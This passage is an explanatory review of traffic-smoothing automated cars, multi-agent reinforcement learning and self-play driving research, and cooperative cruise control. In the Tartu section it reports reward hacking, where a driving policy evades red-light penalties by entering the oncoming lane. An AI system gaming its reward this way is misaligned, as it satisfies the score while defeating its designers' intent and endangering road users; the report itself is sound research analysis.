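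The radar sometimes lost the car ahead, for example when it was out of range. If the program then kept the last measured values, the Toyota could remain slower than the traffic and never get close enough to detect the car ahead again. The program therefore gradually increases its estimate of the gap, so the Toyota speeds up until the radar detects the car ahead.

The published analysis covers one wave. Cars ahead of the Toyota repeatedly slowed and sped up, while the Toyota and the cars behind it kept a nearly steady speed for part of the wave. Then the Toyota reached the slowest part of the jam and had to slow too. The standard deviation of speed was 4.4 m/s among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the Toyota and 3.1 m/s among cars up to 400 metres behind it (variances of 19.6 and 9.4 m²/s²).

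The spread of speeds behind the Toyota was 0.69 times the spread ahead of it. A ratio of 0.79 would be low enough to offset the growth of a 40-second wave over 24 simulated drivers.

The researchers also published results for other distances. The table uses the same length of road on both sides of the Toyota.

| Distance ahead and behind | Speed variance behind, compared with ahead |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −74% |
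| 400 m | −66% |
| 600 m | −62% |
| 800 m | −46% |
| 1,000 m | −23% |
| 1,200 m | −10% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

Each row includes the calm traffic directly behind the Toyota. The total is slightly higher at 1,400 metres, so the cars at the far end must have varied much more than those ahead of them.

This is better evidence of smoothing than the distance analysis for the Nissans. Waves tend to grow from car to car, so a fall of half or more directly behind the controlled car is the opposite of what one would expect without it. But this is only one wave, and waves also vary from one group of drivers to the next without any control. Hayat and colleagues show that the wave persisted in lane 1, but this comparison is less convincing than it seems because waves are usually more severe in lane 1 than in lane 3.

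The result also depended partly on human drivers. They could switch the controller on only above 20 mph. If it switched off in slow traffic, they followed its commands by hand, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat watching a computer.

### How much fuel did the test save?

In March 2025 the Berkeley members of the team reported an energy saving of 15 to 20%. The 2024 paper by Jang and colleagues gives a saving of 9% from simulation, but no percentage measured on the road. In a table of earlier work, Ji and colleagues credit the 2025 journal version of that paper with a CO₂ reduction of 12 to 16% from field data, a range that overlaps only slightly with the Berkeley one.

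Any such percentage depends on an estimate of how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the controlled cars, because the test had no such baseline. An estimate based on cars farther behind is subject to all the doubts about comparing cars by distance.

The fuel figures are also estimates. A model calculates them from the type of vehicle, the slope of the road, and the speed and acceleration in the camera data. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes tests of the project's models against real vehicles, and notes that the claimed energy improvements depend heavily on how precise these models are. The project aimed for an improvement of at least 10%.

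The study by Ji and colleagues helps to judge whether 15 to 20% is plausible. They used the recorded traffic speeds to reconstruct more than 500,000 drives through the camera zone. For each one, a program calculated the smoothest possible drive with the same start, end and travel time. The smoothed car could never get ahead of the original car or fall more than 0.1 mile (160 metres) behind it. They then compared the emissions of the two drives using MOVES, the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard model.

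Passenger cars emitted 9.8% to 14.1% less CO₂ on average, depending on the lane. Most of this saving needed little room, since cars saved 6 to 11% with a limit of 32 metres. Heavy trucks saved 26 to 32%.

A real controller would struggle to match these savings because the program is given the whole drive in advance. But the calculation smooths one car at a time and leaves out any benefit to the cars behind. The mix of cars and trucks also affects the total. A saving of 15 to 20% across ordinary traffic is therefore possible but high, particularly with so few controlled cars. It is more plausible for the cars directly behind them than for the whole highway.

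The study also found the smallest savings on the most congested day, when an accident or other incident had closed several lanes. In the simulations of the learned controller, by contrast, savings were largest on the recordings with the most waves. A likely reason for the difference is that a car can absorb a short slowdown in 160 metres, but not a long jam.

Ji and several co-authors also worked on the 2022 test, and no outside group seems to have published its own analysis of that week's data. Caltrans reports that initial tests showed fewer phantom jams and that researchers were still reviewing the data. It also reports that smaller tests followed in California in late 2023.

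### Copies that rarely met

The test showed that about 100 cars can run the same network in ordinary rush-hour traffic without exchanging messages. It gives much less evidence about how the controlled cars affect one another. They were seldom next to each other, because they usually had 25 or more human drivers between them, and on a highway they never had to work out which goes first at a junction.

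The controlled cars could still have affected each other through the waves. A wave takes about 27 minutes to cross the camera zone and meets about ten or more controlled cars in each of the three lanes. Researchers could use the recordings to check whether each controlled car left the traffic smoother for the next, as in simulation, by sorting the traffic by how many controlled cars a wave had already passed. The published analysis uses only the distance to the nearest controlled car, so it doesn't distinguish traffic behind the first from traffic behind the tenth.

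The Toyota result is a reason to doubt that the smoothing effects of separate controlled cars added up. The Toyota's effect began to fade after about 600 metres, roughly the distance between controlled cars in a lane. The 1,400 metres behind it that Wednesday probably included one or two Nissans with the learned controller, yet the speed swings returned. The Nissans may have smoothed traffic less than the Toyota did, their controllers may have been off, or there may have been no Nissans in that stretch.

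The same number of cars could have tested copying much more strongly if all 100 had driven in one lane, on a loop as long as the camera zone. With half of them heading west, that lane would have had a controlled car every 135 metres, or about one car in seven at 10 metres per second. That is close enough for each to have a clear effect on the next, and the other lanes would have provided a comparison on the same morning.

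## What changes when the cars learn together?

The network in the Tennessee cars learned among simulated human drivers, and on the road those cars seldom met one another. Developers can prepare a policy for traffic with many automated cars by training the cars together in the same simulation. However, cars trained only with each other can come to depend on behavior that other drivers don't share.

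### Three ways to train many cars

In *independent learning*, every car has its own network, learns from its own recordings, and treats the other cars as part of its surroundings. Those surroundings keep changing because the other cars are learning too. Suppose car A learns to leave room at a merge because car B always pushes in. If B meanwhile learns to wait, A's lesson is out of date. PPO suffers less from this than algorithms that reuse old recordings, because it discards its recordings after each round. But a hundred cars still need a hundred networks, each trained on only one car's experience.

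In *self-play*, all the cars run a shared policy and all their recordings go into the same update, so a simulated street with 50 cars yields 50 times as much experience per step as one car would. The traffic also drives better as the policy improves, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum.

But self-play does not quite optimize the traffic as a whole. PPO evaluates each action using data collected while all the other cars used the old weights. An update therefore favours changes that would help a car if no other car changed, even if they would leave every car worse off when all adopt them. If each car is rewarded for reducing its own travel time, the result can be traffic in which every car follows closely and brakes hard, although all of them would arrive sooner if they all left more room.

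Developers can add a *central critic* to either arrangement. The critic is the second network in PPO, which predicts future reward. In simulation, it can receive the positions and actions of all the cars, so it can account for a car losing reward because another car cut in, rather than because of something it did itself. Each policy still receives only its own car's observations, so developers can discard the critic after training. The CIRCLES team took a small step in this direction by giving extra information to the critic of its single learning car. A full central critic is harder to scale because its input grows with the number of cars.

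### Crediting one car for the traffic

A car that smooths a traffic wave mostly helps the drivers behind it, so a reward based only on its own trip does little to encourage this behavior. Giving every car the average reward of all the cars encourages it more but makes learning much slower.

Suppose a hundred cars each learn from their average reward, and one of them brakes more gently, which raises its own reward by δ. The average rises by only δ/100. If each car's reward also varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of σ, the average has a standard deviation of σ/10. The ratio of effect to noise is then δ/(10σ), compared with δ/σ for the car's own reward. Because noise in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, it takes 100 times as much data to detect that the gentler braking helped.

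Designers therefore usually share rewards only partly. The CIRCLES team, for example, counted the fuel use of only the 24 drivers behind each automated car toward that car's reward. Including other drivers' fuel use would only have added noise.

Another approach is to estimate each car's own contribution. If R is the reward of the whole group, the credit for car i is

Dᵢ = R(what all the cars did) − R(the same, but with car i taking a default action)

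Any gains or losses the other cars would have had anyway cancel out. The second term describes a hypothetical outcome, so training needs either a central critic to predict it or a simulator that can return to an earlier state and run the alternative.

Credit is also hard to assign over time, because a car's action can take hundreds of steps to affect the traffic behind it. Jang and colleagues describe a hierarchical method to address this, which the CIRCLES team did not deploy. One network, the manager, sets a desired speed for the automated car, and a second, the worker, has a fixed number of steps to reach it. The worker's reward depends on how closely the car matches that speed, so it gets feedback quickly. The manager makes far fewer decisions and can explore their long-term effects more easily. In simulation, the cars learned to open gaps large enough to stop waves from spreading.

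### Many learners on Interstate 210

Early experiments in joint training aimed to increase throughput. In *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) simulated a bottleneck modelled on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. Automated cars raised its throughput by 20% when they made up 5% of traffic, and by 33% when they made up 40%. The learned controllers worked across different shares of automated cars, while the hand-designed controllers they tested got worse as soon as the share changed. The large number of interacting cars also made training difficult. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* (2021) reports nearly optimal throughput at simulated junctions without traffic lights.

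The CIRCLES team's earlier simulation of Interstate 210 in California is closer to the Tennessee project. It used a calibrated model of part of the freeway, which was then a candidate site for the team's tests. A low speed limit of 5 metres per second set off the traffic waves. One car in ten was automated, and each automated car was rewarded for low energy use.

The learned controller cut fuel consumption by 25%, averaged over all the vehicles, without reducing throughput. It also beat FollowerStopper, the hand-written program from the ring experiment, even though FollowerStopper was given the speed limit as its target speed. The team trained the controller at only one speed limit and one share of automated cars, and the 25% figure applies only to that combination. The same network still saved fuel with other shares of automated cars. At other speed limits, it did about as well as a FollowerStopper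 set to the current limit, although the network did not receive the limit as an input.

Comparing this with the single-car training for Tennessee first requires converting the units, because using 25% less fuel means getting 33% more miles per gallon. In tests on recordings from Interstate 24, the controller trained as a lone car improved miles per gallon by 17% on average with 10% of cars automated, and by 29% on the recording with the most waves. Those gains are equivalent to using about 15% and 22% less fuel.

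But the two simulations differ in almost everything else that affects the result. On Interstate 210 a permanent slowdown kept producing waves, while the Interstate 24 recordings include stretches of free flow, where there are no waves to smooth. The Interstate 210 simulation had several lanes, while the Interstate 24 simulation had a single lane and an optional model of lane changes. Measuring what joint training adds would require training one policy alone and another jointly, then testing both on the same road with the same simulated drivers.

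*Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (2021) describes policies trained on simple roads and then tested in a simulation of Interstate 210. Those trained without lane changes produced frequent stop-and-go waves. Adding random lane changes to the training made traffic smoother, but when the lane changes were too frequent, the cars learned to leave needlessly large gaps.

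### Why driving is harder for self-play than chess

Self-play is best known from games such as chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such *zero-sum* games, a strategy that its best opponent cannot beat does at least as well against any other opponent. A program can therefore practise against copies of itself and still be safe against strangers, who cannot gain by playing differently.

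Driving has no such guarantee. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes driving as a mixed-motive game, in which road users have their own destinations but must also coordinate. Several ways of coordinating can work equally well, so a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive on the wrong side of the road or in reverse.

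Suppose two cars reach a narrow junction at the same moment. One runs a policy that has learned that the car on the right goes first, and the other runs a policy that has learned that the car on the left does. Each policy crosses without trouble every time when both cars run it. When the cars run different policies, both go and may collide if the "right first" car is on the right, and both wait if it is on the left. Testing each policy only among its own copies would not reveal this problem, and more training among those copies would only strengthen each habit.

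Two cars running identical policies can also get stuck. If both have the same view of the situation, they choose each action with the same probability. In training, PPO picks actions at random according to those probabilities, so sooner or later one car goes and the other waits. When developers test or deploy a policy, they often remove this randomness and make the car always take the most probable action. If waiting is slightly more probable than going, both cars will then wait forever unless something in their surroundings differs.

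### A billion kilometres among copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training system that is the largest demonstration of self-play in driving. One network with six million weights controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Up to 150 of them share a simulated world, each with a random destination. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs less than $8,000 at the researchers' rate per kilometre.

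Each road user gets a reward for its own trip. It gains points for reaching goals and keeping to the lane, and loses points for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movements. This avoids most of the problem of sharing credit, since a collision penalizes both drivers. But the reward doesn't include traffic flow, so we can learn little about stop-and-go waves from the results.

The researchers mainly vary the drivers to keep the network from learning rigid habits. They draw each road user's reward weights at random and give them to the network as an input. Some drivers become cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No driver can see another's reward weights or destination, so the network has to learn to handle unexpected behavior even though it controls every driver.

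Some skills appeared late in training. In one test, stopped vehicles block all lanes of a highway but one. After 100 million steps of experience, summed over all simulated road users, the cars still left their lanes and crashed. After ten billion steps, drivers from the farthest lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion all of them did so reliably. Merging three streams of traffic at a set of road closures took a trillion steps to learn.

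The finished policy beat the best specialized systems on three benchmarks that it had not trained on: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. The last two start from recordings of real traffic. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers blame none of them on the policy. On Waymax it had 187 in 44,097, and they blame five on the policy. These tests put one GIGAFLOW car among other kinds of simulated driver, so they measure how it handles unfamiliar drivers. However, most of those drivers follow simple rules, and the nuPlan and Waymax scenes last only 8 to 14 seconds.

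In a separate long test, copies of the policy drove all the cars, each set to put safety first, with less random noise than in training. Cars averaged 17.5 years and more than three million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, but real drivers face bad weather, poor visibility and people who don't put safety first. The test shows that the learned habits are consistent with one another.

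*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the same principle on a much smaller scale to make reliable simulated traffic for testing other systems. Up to 64 cars shared a network with about 50,000 weights and trained for a day on one graphics processor, in nine-second scenes that started from recorded traffic. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.8% of cars reached their goal, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Leading simulated drivers that learned by imitating people collided in 5 to 6% of scenes.

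A rate of 0.44% is less impressive when scenes last only nine seconds, because it amounts to one collision per car in about 34 minutes of driving. The reward may be partly responsible. Reaching the goal added 1 point, each collision subtracted 0.75, and a car could keep driving after a collision. A car that hit another once and still arrived therefore scored higher than one that avoided collisions but did not arrive.

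Both projects gave the cars the positions of surrounding vehicles as numbers instead of camera images. Self-play from images takes a lot of computation because a large network must run and learn at each simulated step. Rowe and colleagues avoided much of this computation by first training a small teacher policy on exact positions. A camera-based student then drives every car in the scene, and the teacher supplies the correct behaviour for each situation the cars get into. In the usual version of this method, the student drives one car among recorded or scripted traffic, so it gets training data from only that car.

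### The attempt to repeat it in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GIGAFLOW's approach, aiming eventually to run a real car in Tartu, Estonia. Their virtual city has 436 kilometres of lanes. In each episode, 32 vehicles start in an area 200 metres square and drive for 20 to 40 seconds, with random reward weights as in GIGAFLOW. The researchers trained two networks, a Deep Sets model that reduces all its observations to a short summary and a Transformer that can relate each observed object to the others.

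| CARLA benchmark (driving score) | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The Transformer scored lower than GIGAFLOW because it left the planned route, got stuck, and broke rules. It hit other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did.

Some of the recorded rule-breaking results from how violations are scored. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed 84% to a difference in how the offence is defined, since CARLA can record a violation even if the car crossed the stop line before the light changed. In the remaining 16%, the car got around the red light by moving into the oncoming lane. The training penalty applied only to crossing the stop line, which didn't extend across that lane. This second behaviour is *reward hacking*, in which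 a policy earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

There was no penalty for running stop signs, because the researchers treated them as give-way signs. Of 117 violations, 62% happened when the car had no one to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone but in the wrong place, and in 14% it drove on and created a danger.

The freezing is more relevant to cars in large numbers. Sometimes the policy tried to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved to clear the road. The oncoming car ran CARLA's scripted software, and a copy of the policy in its place might have backed off or steered around. Sisask and colleagues list too much reliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely causes of the low scores.

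We can't tell from the gap between 30 and 93 whether self-play itself is fragile, because the systems also differed in training and size. The Transformer trained on about 57 years of simulated driving and Deep Sets on 630, compared with 9,500 for GIGAFLOW, and both networks are a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. GIGAFLOW also trained on variants of CARLA's own maps, while the Tartu cars had never seen those maps. The Tartu researchers suspect that the unfamiliar maps are why their cars stopped halfway through tight turns.

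### Conventions that work only among copies

In Sisask and colleagues' own scenarios on the Tartu map, the Transformer policy did much better. In 127 of the 128 cases where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes in time. For left turns, it often changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn.

The most informative test consisted of 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between two copies of the policy, one on the main road and one on a side road behind a stop line. In each, the cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. None of the encounters ended in a collision, but this result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 5%.

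By law, the car on the side road gives way, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way instead. When the researchers hid the stop lines from both cars and repeated the test, the order of crossing changed in only one case. The policy seems to have set the order by the cars' positions and speeds, regardless of the sign.

Suppose a human driver takes over one of the cars and follows the law. If the human is on the side road, both cars give way in the 59% of cases in which the policy would have yielded on the main road. This causes delay and may end in a standstill. If the human is on the main road, the policy's car pulls out in the same 59% of cases, in front of a driver who has no reason to brake. The policy reacts to how other cars move, so it will often stop, but it has less room to do so than in training, where the other car was already slowing down.

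The crosswalk test fits this explanation, because pedestrians were the only group in the Tartu simulation that never adapted to the cars, walking fixed paths regardless of traffic. The policy learned to avoid them, usually by driving behind someone already crossing. It stopped for only 39% of the pedestrians waiting at the kerb.

Data from the end of training suggest that safety among the copies depended on both drivers being cautious. About 10% of the vehicles were penalized very little for collisions. Pairs with at least one of these vehicles made up 19% of all possible pairs but 49% of the collisions, and the other driver's caution made little difference.

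Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested this dependence on familiar partners more widely. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, puts one car among eight kinds of traffic in 1,000 difficult scenes and 1,000 random ones. They trained a self-play policy for up to 100 billion steps, and its rate of at-fault collisions was close to zero when it drove among copies of itself. The rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and it did not fall steadily with more training. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

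The table gives scores out of 100 on the difficult scenes. A run scores zero if the car fails to reach its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision, and otherwise earns points for comfort and lane-keeping. PDM, the rule-based planner, considers 15 possible speeds at each step and picks the best. The hybrid uses PDM until none of its options works, then switches to the self-play policy.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner | Hybrid |
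|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59 | 29 | 74 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 45 | 24 | 57 |
| SMART, an imitation of human drivers | 47 | 30 | 63 |
| Recorded humans, who do not react | 37 | 21 | 52 |
| Another self-play policy, aggressive | 46 | 21 | 53 |
| The same, normal | 43 | 14 | 47 |
| The same, cautious | 40 | 8 | 39 |
| A mixture of the three styles | 43 | 13 | 45 |

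Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play policy overfits to its training partners. The scores alone do not prove this, because the rule-based planner, which never trained with other cars, also does better among the self-play cars than in almost every other kind of traffic. When the traffic switches from self-play cars to the Intelligent Driver Model, the self-play policy's score falls by 24% and the rule-based planner's by 18%. Some of the effect must come from the self-play cars being accommodating towards everyone. Both explanations can hold, because training among accommodating cars does little to teach a policy how to handle others.

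### Varied partners and a little human data

One remedy is to train with a wider range of partners, as GIGAFLOW does by randomizing reward weights. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this effective but note that it needs a huge amount of training and that someone still has to choose the range of weights. *SHRED* (2026) goes further and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own movement models, rewards and ways of choosing goals, whereas GIGAFLOW uses the same movement model for all of them.

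Another is to add data from real drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate human driving, then froze it and used it as an *anchor* during self-play. The training minimizes

L = L_PPO + λ · average of D_KL(anchor, policy)

where L_PPO is the usual PPO objective written as a loss, λ sets the strength of the anchor, and D_KL measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's in the same situation. Suppose the anchor yields with a probability of 90% and goes with 10%. A policy with the same probabilities has a penalty of 0. One that yields half the time has a penalty of 0.37, and one that yields only 1% of the time has 3.8. Small departures are cheap, so the policy can still improve on the anchor, but abandoning a common human habit is expensive.

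The rest of the reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes, once with a copy of the policy controlling every vehicle and once with the policy controlling a single car while the others replayed recorded human driving.

| Training | Human data | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among recorded humans | Left the road among recorded humans |
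|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and the remaining ones were milder. The plain self-play policy had about 50 at-fault collisions in which a car's speed changed by more than 15 mph, while the best anchored policy had about one. The anchored cars kept longer gaps and yielded more at junctions. The plain self-play cars tended to rush, finishing a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the anchored cars.

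The improvement is more limited than these figures suggest, because the anchored cars left the road more than twice as often. The share of runs that reached the goal without a collision or road departure was 96.7% without human data and 96.8% with 30 minutes of it. An earlier project, *SPACeR* (2025), used a large model of human driving as its anchor. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues note that training that model required the full Waymo dataset of recorded traffic.

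The last row of the table shows what happens when a policy built for one car is copied. SMART learned from human recordings and never trained among its own copies. Counting all collisions regardless of fault, it collided in 4.4% of cases among recorded humans and 6.1% among copies. The policy that trained in self-play with half an hour of human data did better among copies, colliding in 0.2% of cases compared with 2.0% among recorded humans. Another experiment shows that performance depends on the training partners. Policies that trained directly against the recordings had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of cases against those recordings, but collided in 0.8 to 1.2% of cases among copies.

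Recorded drivers are poorly suited to testing conventions, however, because they do not react. They cannot wait for a car that hesitates or get annoyed at one that pushes in. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault rate of the anchored policies rose to between 2.1 and 2.8%, although in some of these scenes a recorded car cuts in so abruptly that no driver could avoid it.

### Retrying the failures

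In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the failures that remain after 100 billion steps of self-play with varied reward weights. On the difficult scenes of BehaviorBench, their starting policy completed 68% of the tasks, ran out of time in 23%, and collided or left the road in the other 9%. Most of the failures were therefore cars that kept yielding or sat in a deadlock, as happened in Tartu.

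*Counterfactual post-training* starts with a policy that has finished its normal training. When a simulated car fails, the program rewinds by up to six seconds, to a moment when the critic's estimate of the car's prospects was still fairly high. It replays the scene five times with different reward weights, from cautious to aggressive, and lets the surrounding cars react each time. It keeps a retry only if the car completes the task and no other vehicle has a new or earlier collision as a result. It then reruns the scene with fresh random numbers, in case the success was luck. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the surviving retries under its normal weights. The method resembles the credit formula given earlier, except that the comparison is a rerun of the simulation with a different driving style.

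The extra training was only 1% of the original amount. The average score over the eight kinds of traffic rose from 58.5 to 66.6 on the difficult scenes and from 66.8 to 75.9 on the random ones. The new policy completed 46% of the difficult tasks on which the old one had timed out, while the same amount of extra ordinary self-play solved 5% of them. The new policy also failed about 5% of the tasks that the old one had completed. Wei and colleagues also adapted the human anchor of Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues to the same 1% of extra training. The anchor left the score on the difficult scenes almost unchanged, at 58.7, and raised the score on the random scenes to 69.9. Adding an anchor at the end of training is a weaker use of human data than training with it from the start.

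Much of the gain is possible without further training. Setting the old policy's reward weights to aggressive raised its score on the difficult scenes from 58.5 to 69.9, above the new policy's score with normal weights. But its at-fault collision rate rose from 3.8% to 4.4%, compared with 2.6% for the new policy with normal weights. With aggressive weights, the new policy scored 73.6 and its at-fault collision rate was 1.9%. The retries seem to teach the car when to press ahead, which a general increase in aggression cannot do.

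Four of the eight kinds of traffic in this test use the same network as the starting policy, with different reward weights. The gains over ordinary self-play were largest in the traffic least related to that policy, at 10.0 points among recorded humans, 8.8 with the Intelligent Driver Model and 8.7 with SMART. They were smallest, at 5.7 points, in the cautious traffic from the shared network. Wei and colleagues checked for harm to other vehicles when they selected the retries, but they did not measure how the finished policy affected the vehicles around it. A car that has learned to stop waiting could be shifting some of the delay or risk to the drivers it no longer waits for.

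## What does communication between the cars add?

Cars that were trained together still have to predict what the others will do from how they move. Messages can make some of that prediction unnecessary, and how much depends on what the messages contain.

| Content of the message | What the receiving car can do with it |
|---|---|
| Position and speed | allow for a car hidden behind a lorry or a building |
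| Acceleration | start braking before the gap has noticeably shrunk |
| Planned path | make room for a turn or lane change before it begins |
| Sensor data, or the *features* a network has extracted from them | detect pedestrians and obstacles from another viewpoint |
| Proposals in ordinary language | agree on who goes first where no rule settles it |

### Following the leader's acceleration

*Cooperative adaptive cruise control* adds a radio link to ordinary adaptive cruise control, so that each car receives the acceleration of the car ahead. This helps because radar measures only the gap and the closing speed, which change more slowly than acceleration. A tenth of a second after the car ahead starts braking at 2 m/s², its acceleration has already changed completely, but it has slowed by only 0.2 m/s and the gap has shrunk by only one centimetre.

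The effect on stability follows from the earlier calculation for a line of cars. Suppose the follower adds a fraction k of the leader's acceleration to its own. The response from one car to the next becomes

G = (f_s − kω² + iω·f_r) / (f_s − ω² + iω·(f_r − f_v))

and, for k between 0 and 1, no wave grows if

f_v² − 2·f_r·f_v − 2·(1 − k)·f_s ≥ 0

The last term is the reaction to the gap, which makes traffic unstable. The radio link cancels a fraction k of that term. For the simulated Tennessee drivers at 10 metres per second, using 16% of the leader's acceleration would be enough to make their line of cars stable.

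The cars that Gunter and colleagues tested in a line of seven need much more help to keep a line stable. The table gives the shortest time gap at which a line of these cars would be stable, calculated from the reaction strengths fitted to the real car.

| Share of the leader's acceleration used | If the car reacted instantly | With the fitted delay of 0.95 s |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 s | 3.5 s |
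| 50% | 1.3 s | 2.3 s |
| 80% | 0.6 s | 1.6 s |

At 30 metres per second, with five-metre cars, a lane carries about 980 cars an hour at a gap of 3.5 seconds and 2,040 at 1.6 seconds. By allowing the shorter gap, the link doubles the capacity of a stable lane, even when the cars respond slowly. Better controllers depend less on the link. In the simulations of *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021), ordinary adaptive cruise control was stable at time gaps above about half a second, and the cooperative version was stable at every gap tested.

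Engineers have also built the system into real cars. *String-stable CACC design and experimental validation, a frequency-domain approach* describes a version in which each car communicates only with the nearest car ahead, which was enough to allow small gaps. In *Design and experimental evaluation of cooperative adaptive cruise control*, Ploeg, Scheepers and colleagues (2011) aimed for time gaps well below one second and treated string stability as essential.

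A learned policy can use the same signal as one more input. Backpropagation then gives k along with the other slopes, so the stability check still works.

### Late and lost messages

Suppose the leader's acceleration arrives θ seconds late. For a car that otherwise reacts instantly, no wave grows as long as the condition above holds and

1 − k² ≥ 2k·f_r·θ + k·f_s·θ²

With the values for Gunter and colleagues' car, a follower that uses 80% of the leader's acceleration can tolerate a delay of about 0.6 seconds. A follower that uses all of it has no margin for delay, because the left side is zero.

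Because of communication delay, cars cannot simply copy each other at a fixed distance. A follower that repeats the leader's movements 0.05 seconds late ends up at a time gap of 0.05 seconds, which is 1.5 metres at 30 metres per second. That distance varies with speed, so a controller that holds a fixed distance works against it. *A Review on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) Systems* (2018) concludes that a fixed distance cannot guarantee string stability if each car receives data only from the car ahead, whereas a constant time gap can. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) simulates two remedies for a delay of 0.05 seconds. Compensating for the delay kept the cars closer to their intended distance but made the requested acceleration overshoot slightly more. Adding a time gap equal to the delay reproduced the leader's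 acceleration closely but left the cars farther apart at high speed.

Delay matters more in an emergency stop. If both cars brake equally hard but the follower starts θ seconds late, it travels an extra distance equal to its speed times θ. At 30 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 9 metres, half the distance between cars at a time gap of 0.6 seconds.

A lost message has the same effect as extra delay. At ten messages a second, each loss adds a tenth of a second. Even if 30% of messages fail independently, the chance that three in a row fail is only 2.7%, so frequent sending makes up for an unreliable channel. But failures often happen together, for example when too many cars are using the same channel, and then the car has to rely on its radar.

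The fallback requires a longer gap. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for a Platoon of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) analyses four combinations of working and failed links and derives a range of stable time gaps for each. In the example above, the gap has to grow from 1.6 to 3.5 seconds, which adds 57 metres at 30 metres per second. A car that drops back at 2 metres per second takes almost half a minute to do this, and the line is unstable in the meantime. If ten followers lose their links at once, the last has to fall back 570 metres, so a radio fault can cause the kind of slowdown that the link was supposed to prevent.

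### Sixteen miniature cars

Cars can also use the radio to announce lane changes. In an early experiment, described in *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving*, Hyldmar, He and Prorok (2019) tested this with 16 cars at 1:24 scale on a two-lane track about 16 metres long. After 20 seconds, one car stopped and blocked its lane for the rest of the 200-second run.

In the self-interested version, the cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and changed lanes only when the move was safe and worthwhile according to a rule. A queue of up to five cars formed behind the blockage. In the cooperative version, a car that wanted to change lanes sent its intended position to cars within two metres, which reacted as if a vehicle were already there. Cars behind that position slowed to make room, cars just ahead of it sped up, and no lasting queue formed.

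| Driving style | Self-interested (cars per second) | Cooperative (cars per second) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.245 | 0.330 | 35% |
| Aggressive | 0.277 | 0.393 | 42% |

Besides making announcements, the cooperative cars accepted harder braking by the car behind when they changed lanes, which let them use smaller gaps and probably explains part of the gain. The rules were hand-written, and one workstation did all the planning using positions from a motion-capture system. Hyldmar and colleagues noticed no delay in communication and left the study of delayed messages to future work.

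### Sharing what the sensors detect

Recent work adds messages between cars to end-to-end driving networks. The MDrive benchmark of Coscoy and colleagues tests cooperative driving in 225 simulated scenarios, of which 67 recreate recorded traffic, 112 involve difficult interactions such as motorway merges and deadlocked junctions, and 46 come from an earlier negotiation test. Cooperative systems generally performed better than non-cooperative ones, but sharing perception did not always improve planning. Negotiation made driving worse in complex, dense traffic, although Coscoy and colleagues had expected cooperation to help most in dense merging traffic and where the view is blocked.

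*CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists the published driving scores next to those of its own system. The published scores work much like those on Bench2Drive.

| System | What the cars exchange | Negotiation (46) | Interaction (112) | Recorded traffic (67) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | nothing | 83.6 | 75.8 | 71.0 | 76.8 |
| CoSel, planner only | nothing | 86.0 | 76.9 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
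| CoDriving | sensor features | 84.0 | 79.1 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
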